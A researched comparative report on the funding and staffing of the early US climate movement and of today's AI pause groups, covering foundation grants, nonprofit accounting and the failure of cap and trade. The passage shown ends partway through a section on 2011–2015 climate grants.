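# Funding and staffing of the early climate movement compared with AI pause activism

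## The comparison and how advocacy budgets are counted

AI pause activism is the public campaign to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. Its groups date from 2023 or later and are small, although polls show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The groups may be small because few people want a pause enough to act, because almost nobody has funded the slow work of organizing supporters, or both. The climate movement is useful for testing these explanations because tax returns, foundation reports and later histories document its spending over more than three decades.

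Far more people are concerned about the pace of AI development than have joined protests against it. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties said it was too quick (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). On October 20, 2026, Irreplaceable, an advocacy group launched that August, held a walkout to "freeze AI" across 50 US cities and college campuses. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). A protest a month earlier also drew about two dozen (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). In London, about 1,000 people marched for a pause on November 21 (CiudadCCS,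 *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*). PauseAI organized that march, and hundreds joined another two weeks later, led by the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug UK (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

If demand is weak, these crowds are about the size one should expect. Polls count mild and strong opinions equally. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argued for much stronger public pressure on governments to act on AI risk, yet conceded that the issue "isn't yet extremely important" to the majorities who worry about it. Wanting slower development also differs from wanting a halt, and Americans preferred slowing to stopping in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same September. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a different explanation for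 small protests from Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, who said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting."

PauseAI blames a lack of resources. Its 2026 appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, put the group's total resources since 2023 at $600,000 and described a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its case but could not act without public support. In the discussion under the appeal, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia described a first meeting with a politician's office, where a staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys showed that four in five Australians worried about its harms. The co-founder's first email had taken about six hours to draft. The chapter now shares sample emails and sends experienced volunteers along to first meetings. These accounts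 plausibly show how concern goes unheard for lack of some fairly inexpensive help, but they come from people who are raising money, and they do not show that paid organizers would have produced large protests.

The two explanations are hard to separate using present-day evidence, partly because each reinforces the other. Elmore complained in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, stayed away from protests and then cited the low attendance as a reason to dismiss a pause. A donor who reasons that way will not give, and the next protest will be small too. Cases in which money reached a public movement at a known date could help separate the explanations, because one can compare turnout before and after. The climate movement offers several such cases, but fewer than its large funding totals suggest, because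 only a small share of the money went to mobilization.

### What a pause means and who campaigns for it

A pause is a legal stop on training AI systems above some level of capability. PauseAI (2024) set the level at GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and wanted the stop to last until developers know how to build stronger systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The leading companies passed that level long ago, so a pause agreed today would have to start from a higher one. Individual countries, above all the United States, could begin alone, but PauseAI expects no country or company to hold back for long while its rivals continue, so it asks for a global agreement. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a pause with an international AI safety agency, which would be enforced through control over the supply of AI chips. Campaigners think enforcement is feasible because few companies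 make these chips.

Two of the main groups use the name PauseAI. PauseAI Global, founded in 2023, coordinates national chapters outside the United States, including PauseAI UK and PauseAI Australia. PauseAI US, which has its own leader and budget, describes itself as a grassroots nonprofit working for an international pause. Irreplaceable is a borderline case. It asks for "a slowdown", by which it means preventing systems that pose existential risks, but it also makes demands about jobs and corporate power, and some signs at its San Francisco rally were about data centers and water. Climate campaigners are already involved in this activism. Irreplaceable's founders include several climate activists, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Sunrise Movement, a US youth climate group, as a partner.

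### Insider work, mobilization and organizing

Advocacy money buys three quite different things, and much confusion about movement budgets comes from adding them together.

Insider work is policy analysis, lobbying, litigation and negotiation with officials or companies, done by professional staff. In the US Climate Action Partnership, large environmental groups and corporations negotiated a joint blueprint for climate legislation without public involvement and published it in January 2009. Most AI safety work has also been insider work, done in laboratories, government offices and think tanks. Transformer credits it with results such as the 2023 US executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded.

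Mobilization means getting members of the public to act together through protests, calls to lawmakers, petitions or votes. On October 24, 2009, for example, the climate group 350.org coordinated demonstrations in most of the world's countries. Organizing means recruiting and training people to lead others, so that a group can mobilize repeatedly. The Sunrise Movement did this by training young volunteers to start and run local chapters, called hubs.

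The distinction between mobilization and organizing matters when counting budgets. To mobilize people, a group with cash can buy advertising, buses and a stage within weeks, and the result appears in a crowd count. Organizing requires paying salaries for years, with few visible results in the first year. PauseAI makes a similar distinction in the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, contrasting the structured membership it hopes to build with an amorphous mass of people who occasionally get "activated" for some small action. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out to "build the base" in 2026 and does not reach federal legislation until 2029. Financial accounts rarely separate mobilization from organizing, since a field director's salary pays for both, so any split is an estimate.

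### Reading a nonprofit's accounts

The main record for a US group is Form 990, the public tax return that nonprofits file each year, which shows revenue, spending and pay. It is a good source, but it can be misread in several ways.

A group's revenue and spending can differ widely in the same year. Suppose a foundation unconditionally promises a group $3 million over three years. Under US accounting rules, the group records essentially the whole sum as revenue in the year of the promise. If it then spends $1 million a year, its tax returns show revenue jumping and then falling steeply, even though its office and staff stayed the same. Spending is therefore the better measure of a yearly budget, and revenue is useful only when no spending figure exists.

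Many US advocacy groups consist of two legal entities. One is a 501(c)(3), a charity with tight limits on lobbying, and the other is a 501(c)(4), which may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. For example, the Sierra Club is a 501(c)(4), and the Sierra Club Foundation, a 501(c)(3), raises charitable money for its work. Counting only one entity's tax return understates the group's budget, perhaps badly, while adding the two together double-counts any money one paid to the other unless those payments are subtracted.

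New groups often file no return of their own. Instead, a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and holds money for projects with no legal status of their own, reports one total for all its projects, so the new group's first years are not shown separately. The first Form 990 in the group's own name may then cover its third year, making it appear to have gone from nothing to a million dollars in one year. Earlier grants can be traced through private foundations, which must list them on their own returns. Very small US groups, with receipts normally under $50,000, need file only a short electronic notice without financial details, and groups registered abroad generally file nothing in the United States. Figures for these groups depend on what they choose to publish, often in a fundraising appeal.

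Regrantors cause the opposite error, because their money can be counted twice. A regrantor collects money from several donors and gives it out as grants. If a foundation gives a regrantor $10 million and the regrantor passes $9 million to campaign groups, adding up everybody's income gives $19 million, although donors gave only $10 million. The same problem arises on a small scale among the AI pause groups. PauseAI UK costs around £100,000 a year to run, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, and PauseAI Global was funding it until mid-2026. A joint total for the two groups should count money passed between them only once.

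Staff numbers need similar care. Form 990 gives the number of people who received wages at any time in the year, including part-timers and people who left during the year, so it tends to overstate the number of staff. Some paid arrangements also fall between volunteering and employment. PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026, which pays for some extra hours but is far less than a salary. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026), a hostile article in the cryptocurrency press, reported that Irreplaceable was offering $2,000 a week for campaign work. A head count would treat the two arrangements as equal. It makes more sense to count people on stipends as volunteers and people on wages as staff, in full-time equivalents where a group publishes them.

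Membership figures are even less precise. PauseAI has listed more than 2,000 members on its online chat server and more than 100 volunteers. The same list includes a Google advertising grant of $10,000 a month, nominally $120,000 a year, which cannot be used to pay organizers.

### Constant dollars

A dollar in 2009 bought considerably more than a dollar does now, so sums from different years need converting to constant dollars before anyone compares them. Perrins and Nilsen, in *Math calculations to better utilize CPI data*, give the standard method: multiply the old sum by the later price index and divide by the earlier one. The index here is the US consumer price index for all urban consumers. Its average for 2009 was 214.537, according to *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)*, the government's table for that year. For October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer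 Price Index* (2026) gives 337.511. A group that spent $1 million in 2009 therefore had a budget, in 2026 dollars, of

$1,000,000 × 337.511 ÷ 214.537 ≈ $1,573,000.

The same step gives a multiplier for other years. Except for the 2009 figure, the averages below come from *Consumer Price Index, All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)*, a county planning office's compilation of the Bureau's figures.

| Year of spending | Average price index | Multiply by, for October 2026 dollars |
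|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 207.30 | 1.63 |
| 2009 | 214.54 | 1.57 |
| 2012 | 229.59 | 1.47 |
| 2017 | 245.12 | 1.38 |
| 2019 | 255.66 | 1.32 |
| 2023 | 304.70 | 1.11 |

These multipliers compare a yearly average with a single month because the 2026 average is not yet available, which introduces a small error. A larger problem is that the index tracks what households buy, while advocacy groups spend mostly on staff, and wages may not rise at the same rate as prices. Two groups with equal budgets in constant dollars may therefore be able to afford different numbers of staff.

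### Four facts for each case

The comparison uses four facts about each group: years since founding, yearly budget, number of paid staff, and whether money or public turnout came first.

This comparison matches groups by age because a movement's best-known moments usually come late. PauseAI Global is in its fourth year in 2026, if the founding year counts as the first, so it should be compared with 350.org or Sunrise in their fourth years rather than with a march that climate groups held after a decade of work. Founding here means the start of public activity, which may come well before legal registration. The comparison needs both budget and staff because a group can spend heavily on grants or advertising with few employees, or run a large volunteer network on very little money.

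Whether money or turnout came first bears most directly on the question, and it is the hardest of the four to establish. Where a group had large crowds before it had large donors, the money followed existing demand, and the small crowds at AI protests look more like a sign of weak demand. Where grants came first, lack of funding becomes a more credible explanation for the size of the AI pause groups. Even then, the money may not fully explain the turnout, because donors look for groups that already seem about to grow. Nearly every group also had some seed funding, the first money that lets it hire staff or hold a large action, so a few thousand dollars at the start should not count as money coming first.

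## Foundation climate money from the late 1980s to 2007

American foundations began funding climate advocacy in the 1980s, about 25 years before 350.org's 2009 demonstrations. Their early money went mostly to insider work, and much of it passed through one regrantor, the Energy Foundation. Critics have long blamed this pattern for the lack of a public climate movement, and the grant records support part of that criticism.

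### The first grants

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a family foundation in New York, made its first climate grants in 1984. Northrop and Bailey (2010), who ran the program, recount its history in *Sustainable Development Program Review, 2005–2010*. The early grants paid largely for meetings of experts, who were to establish what climate scientists agreed on and then report it to policymakers. The fund's staff hoped for an international scientific panel and a treaty. Governments created the panel in 1988 and agreed the treaty at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, though they had their own reasons for both. Over those years the fund committed less than $1 million to climate, and only a handful of other foundations gave anything.

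The sums stayed small through the 1990s. Between 1995 and 1997, during the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol, fewer than ten US foundations together gave under $4 million for this work, including $700,000 from the fund. Part of the fund's money paid for press work at the Kyoto conference, and Northrop and Bailey say this work helped prompt Vice President Al Gore's unplanned trip there. Several important environmental donors then left the field. The fund saw little prospect of federal action and turned to governors and mayors, spending $10 million over the next six years or so. Its board did not move most of its sustainable development money to climate until 2005.

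The groups that received foundation money had already mostly settled on insider work. Bartosiewicz and Miley's 2013 history of the failed US climate bill describes how the national environmental groups gained members quickly in the 1980s, largely because the Reagan administration was hostile to them, and used the money to move to Washington. In 1981 several of them formed the Group of 10 to coordinate strategy. They invited organizations based on their access to members of Congress, which excluded Greenpeace and others that preferred direct action. In a 1989 Gallup poll, 76% of Americans called themselves environmentalists, but membership in the groups often meant little more than a donation. In one survey, over half of the Environmental Defense Fund's members said they did not really think of themselves as members.

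Insider work had also produced a major success. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cap emissions of sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and let companies trade permits, a scheme the Environmental Defense Fund had helped to draft. Sulfur dioxide pollution later fell by 64%, at a fraction of the expected cost. A donor in 1991 could reasonably have concluded that money spent on lawyers and economists would achieve more than money spent on rallies.

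Foundations also started policy groups themselves, and these groups had a donor before they had any public following. Delfin and Tang (2005), in *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency*, note that MacArthur Foundation money created the World Resources Institute, a think tank, in 1982. Pew started two more Washington groups, the National Environmental Trust and Environmental Media Services, in 1994.

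### How the Energy Foundation worked

The Rockefeller Foundation (separate from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund), the MacArthur Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up the Energy Foundation in 1991. Published figures for its initial funding differ. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Energy Foundation* gives a joint pledge of $20 million. The Rockefeller Foundation records a commitment of $100 million over ten years, and the MacArthur Foundation puts its own share at $50 million, with matching grants from the other two. These figures are probably for the same arrangement at different stages, with $20 million as the first installment.

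A hundred million dollars over ten years is $10 million a year, and the foundation's known grants are roughly in line with that. Delfin and Tang count 147 environmental grants from the foundation in 2000, worth $14.3 million (about $28 million in 2026 dollars). The average grant was $97,000, enough for perhaps one or two policy analysts. Other donors joined over time. The Hewlett Foundation's *Energy Foundation* page lists a 2002 grant of $3.5 million for one year of general support. Giving Compass estimates that the foundation's yearly budget eventually reached about $100 million. The foundation's early staff numbers are harder to establish, and they would be a poor measure of the field's size because most of the people the foundation funded worked for its grantees.

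Donors gave the Energy Foundation large block grants and let its staff choose the recipients. The staff chose a policy goal, usually one that would create a market for renewable energy or efficiency, and funded groups to pursue it. In the mid-1990s, state and federal policymakers were restructuring the electricity industry to make it more competitive. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Evaluation* (2004), Pew and the Energy Foundation redirected a network of groups working on utility regulation in 1995 to respond. From 1996, their joint initiative pressed for public funding and legal mandates for efficiency and renewable energy during the restructuring. The donors thus decided the main strategic question, whether to fight restructuring or to win concessions within it.

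The arrangement kept donors from paying twice for the same work and let a small group make its case to one funder instead of six. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, reports that the foundation takes credit for renewable energy mandates in dozens of states, a wind industry in the Midwest and a solar industry on the West Coast. Many other people worked for those mandates too, so its share of the credit is uncertain. The foundation deliberately looked for policy gains outside the federal government, because a few opponents can block almost anything at the federal level.

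At $10 million a year, the Energy Foundation would have received about $30 million in 1995 to 1997, but Northrop and Bailey count less than $4 million in climate funding from all US foundations in that period. They were evidently counting money for treaty work, while the Energy Foundation's grants were for energy policy. Any total for early climate philanthropy depends heavily on whether it includes energy policy work, such as campaigns for better refrigerators.

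### The case against the funders

The investigative journalist Mark Dowie and two pairs of sociologists (Brulle and Jenkins, and Faber and McCarthy) argued in the early 2000s that this money had weakened the climate movement. As Nisbet summarizes their case, the problem began when several foundations, each with its own philosophy and grantees, handed their decisions to one staff, whose business-friendly preferences then spread through the field. Groups that disagreed had few other funders to turn to. Dowie reported that grantees who questioned the chosen goals were warned that they might lose their funding.

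The critics' main example was the dispute over electricity. Consumer and activist groups worried about who would pay for a competitive market, and the critics charged that the Energy Foundation pushed those concerns aside to accommodate industry. The activist Ken Ward was blunter, later writing in Grist that the lead energy funders had supported a deregulation drive "stage-managed by Enron", the energy trader that collapsed in 2001. Dowie thought the problem went well beyond energy. *Philanthropists Fall Short* (White 2003) quotes his view that foundations too often act as a "drag anchor" on reform.

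By the middle of the decade, before Congress took up the main climate bill, the critics were warning that foundations had built a movement of overly polite reformers who could not beat the fossil fuel industry in a fight over federal law.

The argument is weaker on causation. The national groups formed the Group of 10 a decade before the Energy Foundation existed, and they chose to focus on Washington while their memberships were growing. Foundation money can hardly have caused that choice, although it may well have made it harder to reverse. In the electricity case, if restructuring was coming anyway, bargaining for efficiency money was sensible, and a group that held out for principle might have got nothing. The threats to grantees would be more serious evidence, but they rest on Dowie's reporting, and Nisbet treats them as allegations.

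### What the grant records show

Dowie also claimed that the few foundations willing to make large environmental grants favored the big national organizations. Delfin and Tang, two public administration scholars at the University of Southern California, tested this claim against grant records in a 2007 journal article. The data are in their 2005 working paper.

One study examined 1,118 environmental grants, worth $265.9 million, that 20 California foundations made in 2000. The foundations included Packard, Hewlett and the Energy Foundation. The study used earlier histories to identify 25 "mainstream national" groups, such as the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, 22 of which still existed separately. It classed all other recipients as "others". It coded each grant by geographic reach, activity funded and subject, then tested whether the two categories differed in the number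 and average size of their grants.

The national groups received 11% of the grants and, on the paper's totals, 17% of the money. Their grants averaged $367,000, against $222,000 for other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grants for "direct action and services", the category that includes grassroots organizing and protest, made up about a fifth of the grants with a coded activity. National groups and others received them at similar rates. In *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency*, Delfin and Tang (2007) interpreted the pattern as a mix of donors matching grants to expertise and donors with varied interests. They concluded that giving was far more complicated than the critics' sweeping statements suggested.

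This is good evidence against the claim that foundations gave nearly everything to a few famous organizations, but much weaker evidence about climate funding, because the sample contains so little of it. More than half the money went to land conservation, and Packard alone supplied 69% of the total. Only 36 grants, worth $3.2 million, concerned the atmosphere, a category that included both climate change and ordinary air pollution. National groups did far better in that category than in the others.

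| Grants in 2000 by 20 California foundations | All environmental subjects | Atmosphere | Energy and transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 1,118 | 36 | 144 |
| Total | $265.9 million | $3.2 million | $12.9 million |
| National groups' share of grants | 11% | 28% | 8% |
| National groups' share of money | 17% | 45% | 15% |
| National groups' average grant | $367,000 | $143,000 | $162,000 |
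| Others' average grant | $222,000 | $68,000 | $83,000 |

The energy figures look better for the funders, since 85% of that money went to "others", the groups off the list. But that category includes universities, state-level policy groups and foreign organizations as well as neighborhood activists, which Delfin and Tang acknowledge as a limit of the study. It would also include a twelve-person institute that writes testimony for utility commissions, which is the kind of polite reformer the critics had in mind. Because the study separates famous groups from obscure ones, it does not show how the money was divided between insiders and organizers, which was the subject of the dispute.

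Grouping grants by the size of the recipient's budget gives a less favorable picture. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which campaigns for more grassroots funding, found that half of environmental grant money went to organizations with budgets of $5 million or more and 15% to grassroots groups, as Public News Service (2012) reported. That research came later and covered all environmental work, so it does not settle the question for climate either.

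Delfin and Tang also surveyed the grantees in 2004. Of the 417 US groups they contacted, 117 replied, only two of which worked mainly on the atmosphere. The median group had nine full-time staff and a budget of $1.2 million, or about $2.1 million in 2026 dollars. On average, foundations supplied 40% of a group's budget. Direct action groups depended on foundations more than others did, which suggests that some donors were willing to pay for confrontation, but only ten such groups replied. Most respondents said that foundation money had helped their finances and strategy, and some said it had harmed their leadership. Groups that had lost a grant for disobedience, or never received one, were unlikely to be in the sample.

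On this evidence, Dowie overstated how much the big national groups dominated environmental giving as a whole. The evidence does support the narrower complaint about climate, since the little money in the sample for work on the atmosphere went disproportionately to national groups. Nisbet, who relies on earlier histories for this period rather than a count of grants, also concludes that funders favored insider groups over those that specialized in organizing.

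### Design to Win

In 2006 a group of funders hired a consulting firm, California Environmental Associates, to work out how philanthropy could do the most about global warming. The Packard, Hewlett, Doris Duke, Joyce and Oak foundations and the Energy Foundation sponsored the resulting report, *Design to Win* (2007). People who had built earlier climate philanthropy helped shape the plan. Hal Harvey, who ran the Energy Foundation from 1991 to 2002 according to Energy Innovation's *Hal Harvey*, represented Hewlett on the steering committee.

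The consultants interviewed officials at 28 foundations and estimated that philanthropy was spending about $210 million a year on climate, or $342 million in 2026 dollars. The estimate leaned toward American donors and left out forest protection that was not specifically about climate. By comparison, US foundations had given $3.2 billion to health in 2004. The consultants asked for about $600 million a year on top of existing spending, which would have brought the total to roughly $800 million, nearly four times the 2007 level. Nisbet describes the plan as a tripling, from $210 million to more than $600 million a year, which treats the $600 million increase as the total.

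The consultants chose priorities by working backward from the emissions cuts needed. They calculated that to limit warming to 2°C, the world had to cut yearly emissions by 30 billion tons by 2030. They listed possible measures, estimated how much each would save, and narrowed the list by cost, by country and by whether delay would lock in decades of pollution, as building a new coal plant does. The remaining measures would save about 11 billion tons. The consultants then used information from the Energy Foundation to compare earlier grant programs with the emissions they expected those programs to save.

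| Aim of earlier US grants | Total grants | Expected cut in 2030 emissions | Tons per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance efficiency standards | $12 million | 330 million tons | 28 |
| Renewable energy standards | $23 million | 550 million tons | 24 |
| Stricter vehicle fuel economy rules | $25 million | 500 million tons | 20 |
| Stopping conventional coal plants | $16 million | 270 million tons | 17 |

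These extraordinary returns depend on crediting the grants with the whole of each reduction and giving no credit to legislators, regulators and volunteers. The method also put organizing at a disadvantage. A donor who ranked grants by tons of emissions cut per dollar could enter a figure for a refrigerator standard, but would have had none for a group of volunteers trained in Ohio until they helped pass a law.

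The consultants advised donors to educate voters, the media and legislators and to build broad coalitions for energy reform. They also supported coalitions against new coal plants. But in their account of how policy changes, the media inform the public as voters and consumers, while experts try to influence decision-makers. Their investment table has no line for recruiting or training activists. Global Energy Monitor's wiki article *Design to Win* criticizes the consultants for not saying whether grassroots groups in the coal campaign already had foundation money or how donors should fund them.

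The omission followed from the consultants' belief that a carbon price was certain in the United States and Europe, with only its timing and design undecided. They worried most about a badly drafted law, and drafting a good one takes specialists. If a carbon price was certain, paying organizers to create public demand for it would have been largely a waste. The sponsors acted on the plan within a year by founding ClimateWorks, a much larger regrantor, just as the campaign for a federal cap-and-trade law was beginning.

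## The cap-and-trade campaign and the split of foundation money, 2007 to 2015

In 2008 the Hewlett Foundation committed $500 million (nearly $800 million in 2026 dollars) to help create the ClimateWorks Foundation in San Francisco. It was the largest grant in Hewlett's history. Hewlett and its partners, the Packard and McKnight foundations, together promised more than $1.1 billion, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. The donors behind "Design to Win" also backed the campaign for a federal cap-and-trade law, which failed in 2010. Critics blamed them for neglecting organizing, and two counts of their grants give some idea of how much they neglected it.

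### ClimateWorks

ClimateWorks gave much of its money to regional foundations, which regranted it to groups in their own parts of the world. It also paid for networks of experts on subjects such as building codes and vehicle emissions. In China, for example, it funded a program that helped cement factories cut their emissions. ClimateWorks reported that by 2011 its network had made more than 2,500 grants in the United States, China, India, the European Union, Latin America and Indonesia. The $1.1 billion was therefore not set aside for passing an American law.

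Two of the accounting problems described earlier apply here. In *Climate Shift*, Nisbet (2011) traced $461 million of Hewlett's money to a 2009 commitment payable over five years, or about $92 million a year. Counting commitments by date would suggest that Hewlett alone gave more than twice as much in 2009 as all climate philanthropy spent in 2007. Money could also pass through two regrantors before it reached a campaign group. By Nisbet's later count, about half of the $155 million that foundations gave the Energy Foundation between 2011 and 2015 came through ClimateWorks.

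Hal Harvey, the former head of the Energy Foundation, became the chief executive of ClimateWorks. He had trained as an engineer and once owned a company that built solar houses. He told the New York Times that it was good to subject social problems to math, and that ClimateWorks had ranked everything "by magnitude, location and sector."

### The campaign for the bill

The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009. Its main backer outside Congress was the US Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of environmental groups and corporations. The alliance concentrated on negotiating with legislators. Democrats from states with coal, oil or gas reserves reliably vote against limits on carbon, so the alliance counted on its business members to win over Republicans, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). Opponents pushed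 back hard after the House vote, and the Senate dropped the effort in the summer of 2010, according to Loewentheil's study of the campaign. The bill never reached the Senate floor (The Intercept, 2021).

The campaign did not lack money overall. Nisbet estimated that national environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, against $259 million by conservative groups and industry associations, and suggested that the campaign may have been the best-financed political cause in American history. Grist (2011) called part of the comparison dubious and argued that, with oil company advertising included, ads that might undermine the bill outweighed supporters' ads by almost five to one. That ratio includes ads by Shell, which supported cap and trade. Nisbet's totals are also uncertain, because for many groups he simply assigned a share of the budget to climate (80% of the Sierra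 Club's policy spending, for instance). Even a much lower estimate would leave the bill's supporters with well over $100 million a year.

Environmental groups had less freedom than their opponents in how they spent their money. Only 19% of their climate spending went through 501(c)(4) organizations, while about two-thirds of their opponents' spending was free for unlimited lobbying and mobilization. A foundation could pay a charity to analyze cap and trade, but US tax law effectively bars it from earmarking a grant for a campaign to get people to call their senators about a bill. Some of the tilt toward analysis therefore came from the law rather than strategy. But foundations can legally pay to train local leaders, so the law does not explain why they funded so little organizing.

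The campaign also made some effort to reach the public. In 2008 former vice president Al Gore announced that his Alliance for Climate Protection would spend $300 million over three years on persuading Americans. The Alliance spent $115 million in the first two years, including $34 million on advertising in 2009. A coalition called Clean Energy Works, which included religious, labor and minority rights groups, employed more than 200 field organizers across congressional districts and took advice from the field director of Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. That is a large staff by the standards of any group in this comparison. But the organizers were working to pass one bill, and field staff hired for a legislative deadline have little time to train new leaders.

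### Foundation grants from 2008 to 2010

*Climate Shift* also contains the first detailed count of the "Design to Win" donors' grants. Nisbet and four graduate students coded 1,248 climate and energy grants, worth $368 million, from nine foundations that had sponsored the plan or aligned their giving with it. They listed money for ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation separately to avoid counting it twice. The total is probably low because only four of the nine foundations had published their 2010 grants when the team collected the data in January 2011. Filling the gaps with each foundation's earlier giving would raise the total to more than $560 million.

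Twenty-five organizations received $182 million of the $368 million, or 49%, although Nisbet in places describes their share as "more than half". His 2018 article also extends the period to 2011. Fourteen of the 25 were leaders in the push for cap and trade. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, received the most, about $35 million, or nearly a tenth of the $368 million.

The coders could put a grant under several headings, so the sums for different purposes overlap. Grants that included policy or economic analysis totaled $48.9 million, those that included educating policymakers $43.4 million, and those that included work on cap and trade $39.6 million. Grants that included "public education or mobilization" totaled $32.9 million, or 9% of all the money. This is a generous upper limit on the money labeled for mobilization, because the heading also covers education and counts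 the full amount of any grant that mentioned either. Grants aimed at business leaders and other philanthropists totaled more than five times as much as grants aimed at students and young adults.

Nisbet later wrote that very few of these grants went to organizing or mobilizing activists. The 2011 tables have no separate line for either, so he based the claim on his reading of the grant descriptions. Another $46 million in grants included general support, some of which may have paid for organizers at groups such as the Sierra Club. Even so, the tables show no sign that organizing was a priority.

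### Why the bill failed

In January 2013, two studies cited the neglect of organizing as a central reason the cap-and-trade campaign failed. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which is smaller than the other Rockefeller charities in this history, commissioned both, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *The Politics of America's Fight against Global Warming*.

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol compared the climate campaign with the one for health care reform. The comparison is apt because both campaigns faced the same president and Congress during the same recession, and both asked for a regulated market rather than a government takeover. Health reform became law in March 2010. Its supporters had built a coalition, Health Care for America Now, that combined lobbying with an extensive grassroots network and pressed Democrats from the left. The climate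 campaign had the US Climate Action Partnership, which in Skocpol's view treated the public as "a kind of background chorus." She urged reformers to build networks of organizations across the country and to keep up the pressure for years.

In the second study, *The Too Polite Revolution*, the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013) looked more closely at the funders and concluded that very little of the campaign's money had reached grassroots organizations. Like Skocpol, they thought the campaign had trusted too much in compromise with industry.

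Carbon Tax Center (2013) reports that leaders of the groups that ran the campaign, including Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund and Dan Lashof of the Natural Resources Defense Council, instead blamed Obama for putting health reform first. The center, which campaigns for an open tax on carbon, blamed the bill's designers for hiding the carbon price instead of defending it. Each explanation suits the people giving it, just as the organizing explanation suits a fund that supports grassroots groups.

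The recession is a more serious rival explanation. Nisbet notes that public concern about climate change peaked in 2006 and 2007, when unemployment was at its lowest for a decade, and fell as unemployment rose. Economists have found a similar link at state and county level. Health reform passed in the same recession, which seems to count against this explanation, but a recession may well hurt the two causes differently. People who lose their jobs often lose their insurance too, so health reform offered them help, while a carbon cap threatened to raise their energy bills in return for distant benefits.

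Party polarization may have mattered even more. Jaffe (2018) writes that leading Republicans and Democrats still agreed in 2008 on what climate research implied. That agreement was already fragile. Skocpol said in an interview with WGBH (2013) that the Republican Party had been discouraging its politicians from any cap-and-trade compromise since 2006, and that the bill's supporters did not notice. Activists of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that grew quickly in 2009, then pressed several swing-state senators into withdrawing their support. Skocpol treats polarization as part of her case because it wrecked a plan that depended on Republican votes. But if Republican senators feared their own party's voters above all, a movement of climate activists, most of them Democrats, might not have moved them either, which is a difficulty for her argument.

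Senate rules made passage harder still, because most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Health reform got exactly 60 votes in December 2009, none of them from Republicans. The climate bill could not pass the same way because several Democrats were likely to oppose it. When Congress passed a large climate law in 2022, it used budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. Leah Stokes, a political scientist who recounts this history in the Belfer Center's *Event Debrief*, also faults the 2009 bill's insider strategy for failing to build a broad enough coalition.

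The comparison with health care cannot show whether more organizing would have passed cap and trade, because the two campaigns differed in other ways too. Health reform had been a Democratic goal for generations, and its supporters had something to be enthusiastic about, whereas Nonprofit Quarterly observed that the climate campaign's moderate, business-friendly position did not attract a grassroots movement. On that view, the public stayed quiet partly because the bill offered little to rally for, and more organizers would have struggled to win support for it. The failure of cap and trade is fairly good evidence that insider work alone was not enough, but weak evidence that organizing would have succeeded, since hardly anyone had funded it on a large scale.

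Some donors came to accept the criticism. Justin Guay, a climate program officer at Packard, said that funders had been "too technocratic, too top down" and politically naïve, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (2018). An independent evaluation of ClimateWorks described its effort as both "brilliant" and "an epic failure." ClimateWorks did not post the evaluation on its website, and it became public only after WikiLeaks released the emails of John Podesta, a ClimateWorks board member.

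### Foundation grants from 2011 to 2015

Nisbet's 2018 study can be used to check whether foundations changed their giving after the criticism. It covers 2,502 grants for work in the United States, worth $556.7 million, from 19 foundations between 2011 and 2015. Eight of the foundations were "Design to Win" funders. Three others were among the country's largest environmental donors, and Nisbet chose the remaining eight for their distinctive approaches, such as opposing fracking (drilling for gas in shale rock) or funding the campaign for institutions to sell their fossil fuel shares. This time each grant has a single code for its main purpose, so the categories add up to the total. The codes are based on the grant's description, the recipient's website and the foundation's program.

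The data have large gaps. The Sea Change Foundation, one of the original nine, is missing because it published too little about its grants. The data cover Bloomberg's foundation only for 2012 and 2013, and ClimateWorks only for 2011 and 2015. Nisbet warns that the totals are probably substantial underestimates. The mobilization share could be too high, because several of the 19 foundations were unusually willing to fund activists, or too low, because the study leaves out the small foundations and individual donors that new groups often rely on. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* points out that the Nathan Cummings Foundation paid for both of Nisbet's studies and had given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank critical of mainstream environmentalism. That connection is more of a concern for his conclusions about nuclear power than for his calculations.

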